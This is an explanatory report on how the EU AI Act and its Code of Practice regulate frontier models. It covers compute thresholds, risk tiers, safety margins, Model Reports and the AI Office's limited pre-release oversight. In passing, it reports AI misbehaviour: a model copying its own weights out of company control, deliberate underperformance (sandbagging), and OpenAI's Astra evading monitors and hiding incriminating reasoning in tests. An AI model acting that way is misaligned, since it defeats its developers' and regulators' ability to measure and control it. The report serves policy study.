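Because the Act compares models with the best ones available, the Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve. A new model could therefore fall outside the class even if it could help someone build a weapon just as well as an older model that the Commission had placed in it. The developer might reply that its model adds little danger when more capable ones are already available, but that would be true only if those models' safeguards were also easy to get around.

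### Is the threshold too low?

The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice warned that the compute threshold would capture too many models. A calculation using the guidelines' figures supports this. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 23 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already over the threshold, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 would be far behind the best by late 2026, but if its training took as much computing, its developer would still have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption.

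A low threshold also makes it less likely that the rules leave out a dangerous model, which nobody would then have to test for systemic risks. Leaving one out is a worse mistake than making the developer of a harmless model spend time and money on compliance. But each extra model takes up time that the AI Office could spend on the most capable ones.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. In late November 2026, however, the Commission's online text of the Act still gave the figure as 10^25, and the Digital Omnibus had not changed it.

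### The four duties

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. The *Code of Practice* (2025) adds detail to each of them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises its measures:

| Duty | What Article 55 requires | An example of what the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | State-of-the-art tests, including documented attempts to make the model misbehave | Tests for each systemic risk that the developer has identified |
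| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Covers risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, and their sources | Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation |
| Report serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures | Deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days when an incident affects critical infrastructure |
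| Secure the model | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Protection until the developer deletes the parameters or publishes them |

The Commission's guidelines interpret the third duty broadly. Serious incidents include major cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control.

The Code waives its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, although it might have specialised abilities that the downloadable one lacks.

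These duties come on top of those that the European Commission's *Article 53* lists for providers of all general-purpose models. Every provider must write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, give information about its model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless their models have systemic risk.

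### No certificate and no acceptable level of risk

In some respects the Act requires less of the developer of a frontier model than of the company with the CV-screening tool:

| | CV-screening tool | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Yes, by the provider | No |
| Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Yes | No |
| Permission from an authority before release | No | No |
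| Test for the remaining risk | It must be "judged to be acceptable" | None in Article 55 |
| Numerical limit on risk | None | None |

The fourth row matters most for the burden of proof. Article 9 at least requires the CV company to reach a conclusion about the remaining risk, but Article 55 requires a model's developer to "assess and mitigate" risks without stating how far it must reduce them.

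If a developer found that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and added a filter that stopped half of such requests, it could argue that it had assessed and mitigated the risk, as the article requires. The AI Office could reply that a filter this weak is no real mitigation. The Commission's guidelines describe the required measures as "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", which supports the office, but the guidelines are not binding.

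Legislators had reason to write such a general duty, because nobody had an established way to measure these risks when they added it, after the release of ChatGPT. A fixed limit might soon have been outdated or impossible to test, and a code of practice is easier to revise than a law. The disadvantage is that the commitments to set criteria for acceptable risk, and to judge the risk acceptable before proceeding, come from the code, which a developer can decline to sign.

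### What the Code can prove

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts for comment and did not need the participants' consensus. Model developers, whom the Code would govern, had their own workshops with the experts, which gave them better access than civil society groups had. The developers also knew the most about the technology, and the Code would have achieved little if none had signed it. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that it was adequate.

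A developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, but the Code's own objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, contrary to what CSET wrote about the Code's signatories in July 2025. Only a harmonised standard for models would grant that presumption.

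The CV company can therefore gain stronger legal protection by following a standard than OpenAI can by following the Code. The AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had kept all its commitments but still broken the law. This is unlikely, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawyers could read that power as letting the Commission make the Code the only accepted way of complying, even for companies that had refused to sign it. Instead, the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

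This change was drafted carelessly. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer has a procedure for approving one. Recital 41 explains that a code assessed as adequate is enough, but it cites Article 54(2), which covers companies' representatives in the EU, apparently in place of Article 55(2).

According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's comparison, the Commission can still adopt common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

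### Who has signed, and what the others must do

Twenty-six companies initially signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In 2026 the European Commission said that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed it and were implementing it.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has made the same commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI, but it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all.

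Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Article 55 requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Each of these providers has to explain its own approach and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. The AI Office expects them to report to it proactively, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information than signatories do.

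But Article 55 sets no deadline for a company outside the Code to justify its methods to the Commission, and does not require it to wait for the Commission's assessment before releasing a model. Such a company would also have more freedom than a signatory to argue about what the law requires. For example, it could propose testing for a different set of risks, whereas a signatory has promised to examine all four on the Code's list.

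### Models released before August 2025

*Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to redo everything. For example, they need not retrain an old model because information about its training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

How much this extra time matters depends on what counts as the same model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, and it treats everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to such models throughout their life.

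Suppose a developer released a model in May 2025 and gave it much stronger hacking abilities through further training in 2026. On the Commission's reading, this would still be the May 2025 model, and the developer would have until August 2027 to assess and reduce the new risk under Article 55. A signatory might do so earlier under the Code. If the developer had instead started a new training run, the duties would have applied to the new model from the start.

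## How does a developer decide that a model's risk is acceptable?

Under the Code, a developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable using criteria it writes itself. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter promise to proceed with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest that EU rules for general-purpose models come to requiring developers to show that a model is safe, but the strength of the promise depends on how the developer sets and applies its criteria.

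### The framework comes first

A company that signs the *Code of Practice* starts by writing a framework that explains how it will manage the systemic risks of its models. The framework must describe and justify the company's criteria for acceptable risk and outline the safeguards that each level of risk would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

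The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. These deadlines make it harder to fit the criteria to the results, though a company may already know most of its results two weeks before release. The company can also change the framework later, but must record how and why it made each change. It must review the framework at least once every 12 months after release.

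Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

### Finding and measuring the risks

To identify risks, the company lists the harms that its model could cause and works out which of them are systemic under the Act's definition. The four compulsory risks are always on the list, whatever the company's own analysis suggests, and the Code describes them in more detail:

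- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

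The company writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. It then gathers background information (such as records of past incidents), tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Wasil and colleagues suggested numerical limits such as 1 in 100,000, but the Code lets a company express its estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

A test can reveal only the abilities that testers draw out of the model (elicitation). Testers must therefore be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

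Even companies that take testing seriously can fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

### Tiers, margins and the rule on proceeding

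Commitment 4 of the Code covers how a company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. The company may also consider how inclined the model is to misbehave, or the estimated probability of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

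For risks other than the four listed, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Whether it uses tiers or other criteria, it must explain how it will apply them and why they ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The overall risk matters because several individually acceptable risks may be unacceptable together.

The company must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understated its abilities, and people who get around the safeguards. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no formula.

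Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before proceeding:

1. It holds the model back, restricts access to it, or withdraws or recalls it, as necessary.
2. It adds safeguards to the model or protects it better against theft.
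3. It identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new decision.

A company that cannot conclude that a model poses acceptable risk has to wait before releasing it. This requirement is stricter than Article 55, which has no test for the remaining risk, but the company itself decides when its doubts are resolved.

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that keep working when people try to defeat them. A company could filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or give only vetted users access at first. It must consider how it releases the model, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

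### A cyber test in numbers

Suppose a company tests its new model on 200 tasks, each of which involves breaking into a well-protected computer system. Its framework sets four tiers:

| Tier | Tasks solved | What the company requires for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 20% | Basic filters |
| 2 | 20% to below 50% | Better filters and monitoring for misuse |
| 3 | 50% to below 80% | Safeguards that stop at least 99% of experts' attempts to get help with an attack |
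| 4 | 80% or more | No release |

The model solves 76 tasks, or 38%, which would put it in tier 2. But when the company released its previous model, outside researchers with better tools got that model to solve 36% of the tasks, while the company's own testers had reached 30%. The company therefore multiplies the new score by 1.2. It also adds 5 percentage points in case the model improves after release, for example because users connect it to new software.

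| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 76 ÷ 200 | 38% |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | 38% × 1.2 | 45.6% |
| Allowance for later improvement | 45.6% + 5 points | 50.6% |

The company has to treat the model as tier 3. Its testers make 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack, and the safeguards stop 960 (96%). The risk is not acceptable under the framework, so the company cannot release the model yet. It trains the model to refuse more of these requests and limits the most advanced hacking functions to vetted customers. In a new round of testing, the safeguards stop 997 of 1,000 attempts, which is enough to show a rate above 99% at the usual 95% confidence level. The company can now find the risk acceptable and proceed. The model stays in tier 3 because the safeguards limit what users can get from it but don't change its underlying abilities.

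The result depends heavily on numbers that the company chose. If it had multiplied the score by 1.1, the final figure would have been 46.8%, and it could have released the model with tier 2 safeguards. With only 200 tasks, the sampling error is about 7 points in either direction, which is more than the allowance for later improvement. As with the filters on image generators, a low failure rate can still let many attempts through. At 10,000 attempts a month, a 0.3% failure rate would let through about 30.

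### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. That policy has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

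On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused activities that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level, as a company with a safety margin should.

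OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

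OpenAI also tested the safeguards with a set of requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters and monitoring, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

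OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, so its policy had an effect. But its announcement of 1 September gave neither a success rate for all the safeguards together nor a minimum rate they had to reach. The figures showed outsiders that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing, but not whether it was good enough.

Astra also shows why low scores on future tests may deserve less trust. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that this made Astra worse behaved in general, and deliberate underperformance cannot explain a perfect score. But if a later model with similar abilities scored just below a threshold,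 its developer would need a wider safety margin.

Astra has also reached the top tier of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale, but the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. To keep its commitment, OpenAI therefore needs a higher tier, either in the Preparedness Framework or in a separate document for the EU. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect the capabilities of future models.

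### When outsiders must test the model

A signatory must normally have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and enough time, information and access to the model. This access can include a version with few or no safeguards. The evaluators must not be financially dependent on the signatory or under its control.

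In a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), most experts agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce risk, with agreement ranging from 62% to 87% depending on the kind of risk. 98% considered such audits technically feasible.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that hardly any company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Its reviewers thought that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to outside testers limited the testers' independence. A single fee does not necessarily make an evaluator financially dependent in the Code's sense, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

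Under the Code, external evaluators test the model and the company considers their results, but the evaluators cannot veto its decision. A notified body has more power over a face-recognition system because the provider needs its certificate.

One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then treat the lack of an outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

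The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a developer has fully assessed its largest model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. It can skip the external tests for a given risk if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the smaller model to cause that harm.
- The smaller model scores no higher on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
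- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

Skipping parts of the assessment saves work where a new test would probably reveal little. A developer apparently cannot use a model that was only partly assessed as the reference model for a later one, so many small increases in ability should not add up unchecked.

The rules for choosing a reference model are less strict. A developer can use any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, so the reference model may never have gone through the Code's process. If a reference model later loses its status, for example because researchers discover a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessment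 of the newer model. Measure 4.2 would still require the developer to act sooner if it found the newer model's risk unacceptable.

### How companies define unacceptable risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines danger by the severe harm a model could make possible. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, a High capability could amplify existing routes to such harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. The company then assesses whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

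OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, for example by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. But the Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, one of its four compulsory risks, so the framework alone cannot meet OpenAI's commitments as a signatory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets thresholds for several dangers. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses another if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines such a speed-up as two years' worth of progress in one year.

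For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models do not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

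Anthropic also weighs the risks of its models against their benefits to the world, whereas Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits. The two approaches could lead to different decisions about a model that speeds up medical research but makes biological attacks somewhat easier. The Code requires measurable tiers, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

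These policies may not be the frameworks that the companies use for the Code. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, and other companies may do the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a framework template based mainly on the Code, with a section on deciding whether risk is acceptable. METR does not present the template as an ideal framework (METR, 2025).

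### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the summer 2026 edition of its index. It collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+ overall.

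One of the areas was the quality of safety frameworks:

| Company | Signed the Safety and Security chapter? | Grade for frameworks | What the reviewers criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | It dropped its promise to pause on its own |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | Its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | It is unclear who can stop a release |
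| Meta | No | C- | It does not disclose its thresholds |
| xAI | Yes | D | No procedure links its thresholds to decisions on release |
| Mistral | Yes | F | It has published no framework |

The criticism of xAI is the most serious under the Code, because the reviewers could not find a link between its thresholds and its decisions, which Measure 4.2 requires. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since signatories need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The reviewers also found that companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, so the public often can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

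The index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, and the institute could not verify their claims, so the grades are better for comparing what companies have published than for judging whether they keep their commitments under the Code. The experts could also weigh the indicators as they liked. One indicator, in a different area from frameworks, measures a political position more than a safety practice, because it records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe.

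### Can a developer move the bar?

A company that sets its own risk limit can change it when it becomes inconvenient. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

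According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

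Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". They found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause, and warned of a race to the bottom if companies make their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Revising a threshold can be sensible too, because an early definition may measure the wrong thing. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has fixed a flawed threshold or weakened a sound one when the company benefits from the change and also writes the explanation.

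The Code limits this freedom by requiring the company to justify its criteria, make its tiers measurable and keep its framework at the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If all the leading companies relaxed their methods, best practice would decline too, although the state of the art also reflects research outside those companies.

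Measure 4.2 also contains no exception for competition, so a signatory must still find that the risk from its own model is acceptable, whatever its rivals have released. On paper, Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore promised more under the Code than in their own policies.

Some developers want more outside judgement. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation to be required before frontier training runs continue. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a complete, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

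If the company in the cyber example raised its tier 3 threshold to 60% after seeing its result of 50.6%, it would have to give the AI Office the new framework and explain the change. Wanting to release the model sooner would not justify it. But the company might cite new research showing that the test tasks are easier than real attacks, and that research could be correct even if it also served the company's interests. The Code sets no threshold of its own, so the AI Office would have to show why 60% was too high.

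## What does the AI Office see before a model is released?

A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases one of the most capable models. The report contains the company's test results and its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. But the company can release the model before the office has read the report or agreed with it.

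### What goes into a Model Report

Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice* divides the contents into five parts:

| Measure | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | How it built and trained the model, how people are likely to use it, which versions it will release, and what rules the model should follow |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, when that would stop being true, and how the company made its decision |
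| 7.3 Evidence | Risk estimates, test results, sample outputs, safeguards and their limitations, protection against theft, and development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and why the company chose those evaluators or used none |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Discoveries that could change the risks from advanced models generally, such as a much more efficient way of training them |

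Measure 7.3 covers all test results that help to explain the systemic risks. The company must describe how its testers ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how the model's scores compare with people's. The company must also tell the office how much access and support the testers had, so the office can see how long an outside evaluator worked on the model.

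The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If the model deliberately underperformed in 5% of its attempts, there would be only a 23% chance that the samples included one of them. The office would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance, and might still not recognise the behaviour. It can ask for more samples, and signatories have promised to supply "a sufficiently large number".

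The company may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it. That exception could keep important results from the office, for example if secrecy rules in the company's home country covered its tests for nuclear weapons risks. Small companies and small mid-caps may give less detail.

### The reasons for proceeding

Unlike the rules for a high-risk system's safety file, Measure 7.2 expressly requires a "detailed justification" of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margins. The company in the cyber example would have to explain why it multiplied its model's score by 1.2 and added 5 points, and why safeguards that stop 99% of attempts make a tier 3 model safe enough to release.

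The company must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, it could say that the justification fails if outsiders get the model to solve 80% of the test tasks, or if a new trick gets more than 1% of attempts past the safeguards. If either happens, the company has grounds to reassess the model and update its report. The AI Office could also watch for such events itself. However, the Code requires only risk tiers to be measurable, not these conditions. A company could therefore write only "if significant new evidence emerges" and then argue for a long time about whether such evidence had emerged.

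Finally, the company must describe how it decided to proceed, including whether external evaluators or governments influenced the decision. If an evaluator advised against release, the AI Office should be able to learn how the company responded.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies still decide which of their judgements to explain, and how fully. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's public system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document about the model's abilities and risks. When Astra refused a task in certain tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done it and counted the refusal as a success. This cautious choice risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but the system card presents it like any other technical detail. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list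 of the points where such choices arise, so that every company has to explain them and the office can compare the explanations.

The Code already covers part of this. Measure 7.3 requires companies to describe how they scored their tests, so a Model Report should include how they treated refusals. Companies must also keep track of their key decisions and tell the AI Office about them on request. But the office has to know which decisions to ask about, and a public list would help.

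### Is a Model Report a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its author breaks the main conclusion down into smaller claims and shows what supports each one. The cyber company's case could rest on three claims:

1. The model's hacking abilities place it no higher than tier 3.
2. The safeguards stop at least 99% of experts' attempts to get help with an attack.
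3. A tier 3 model with such safeguards poses an acceptable risk.

The company has test results for the first two claims but none for the third, which is a rule from its own framework. To defend that rule, it would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will get past the safeguards, and how much damage they could do. This gap would be easy to spot in a safety case. But a Model Report needs a detailed justification and no particular structure, so the company could write a hundred pages about its tests and one paragraph about the third claim.

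The two documents are otherwise similar. Both give a conclusion about safety and the evidence for it, and a Model Report must also cover assumptions, uncertainties and the limits of the safeguards. The conditions under which the justification would fail are a particularly useful part of both, because a reader can use them to decide where to look for problems.

A safety case suits a general-purpose model less well than a reactor or an aircraft, because the model has no single "given use". The company can describe the uses it expects, but other companies will build products on the model that nobody anticipated during testing. No one outside the company has to review the whole safety case. External evaluators test the model but may never see the reasoning the company builds on their results.

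A safety case does not have to be officially approved to count as one, but some laws require approval before an activity can go ahead. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to write safety cases. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. The Code does not require the AI Office to accept a Model Report before the developer releases the model.

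### When the report is due

The AI Office receives information about a new model in stages:

| What the office receives | Latest time |
|---|---|
| Notification that the model meets or will meet the compute threshold | Two weeks after the company meets the threshold or knows that it will |
| The company's framework, with its criteria for acceptable risk | Five business days after the company finalises it, so about a week before release |
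| The Model Report | The day of release |
| The full report, if the company first sends an interim one | 15 business days later |
| An updated report | Five business days after the company finalises the update |

The office will often have the framework much earlier than a week before release, because the company must finalise it within four weeks of the notification. The office can therefore study the company's criteria while the model is still in training. But the company can wait until the day the model goes on sale to send the results and its explanation of why they meet the criteria.

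A company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, or three weeks, if it sends an interim report without delay and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report only has to contain the reasons for proceeding and the information about wider changes. So the office could receive the company's argument on release day and the test results behind it three weeks later.

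A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident, a large change in the model's abilities, and better test methods that show the old results to be misleading. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update. If the company itself changes the model, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to send the report, so users may get the new version before the AI Office gets the report.

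For its most capable models, a company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on every systemic risk.

None of these deadlines leaves the office time to reply, and Commitment 7 does not provide for it to approve or reject a report. The company has to make its case to a public authority, which is more than the company with the CV-screening tool normally has to do, but it does not have to persuade that authority. If the office finds the argument weak, people will already be using the model while the office decides what to do, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

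One argument for this arrangement is that a waiting period could cause the same delays for models as for high-risk systems. The Code also had little room to make release depend on the office's approval, since the Act does not, and companies might have refused to sign a voluntary code that did. A notice period of two weeks between the report and the release would have been a milder option, giving the office time to raise an obvious problem without giving it a veto.

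### What has happened since August 2025

Outsiders know little about the Model Reports that companies have sent. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the signatories but does not list their reports. The first reports may have been incomplete. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them.

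Besides receiving Model Reports, the AI Office talks to companies directly and sends them formal requests for information. *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (ICT Business) reports that the office has held regular technical meetings with Anthropic under the Code since August 2025. Such meetings could give it an early view of a model, but the public can't tell how much it learns from them. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

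The EU has started testing some models itself. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after negotiations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had released the model to a limited group of approved users. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing. It is also unclear what would happen if the tests uncovered a serious problem.

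Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* explains that these clauses cover situations where a company might change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing more capable but potentially unsafe models. OpenAI adopted such a clause in 2025. The office told the taskforce that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

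This seems more lenient than the Code's rule on proceeding, which has no exception for competition. A company that used such a clause would still have to show in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable, and pointing to a competitor that did it first would not be enough. The office's statements at a meeting cannot change the Code, although they may influence how companies write their reports.

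### What the public and the non-signatories' regulators get

Signatories must publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but need not include the full reasons for proceeding.

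Many developers publish system cards anyway, and these vary widely. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' disclosures about outside safety tests. OpenAI listed nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, though it had the final say on which of their findings appeared in its system card. Google DeepMind did not name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4. For a new model, a signatory must tell the AI Office which outside testers it chose and why, even if it does not tell the public.

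Companies outside the Code, such as Meta, do not have to write a Model Report. The Commission suggests that they justify their own approach with a "gap analysis", which compares their safety measures with the Code's. The office could learn as much from a careful gap analysis as from a Model Report. But the company would not have to submit it by release day, and could decide whether to include its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. A signatory that found Model Reports too burdensome could switch to this route, because it may withdraw from the Code at any time.

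### Can the office read what it receives?

Published figures for the office's staff differ. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, July 2026) put the "evaluation unit" at 36 people.

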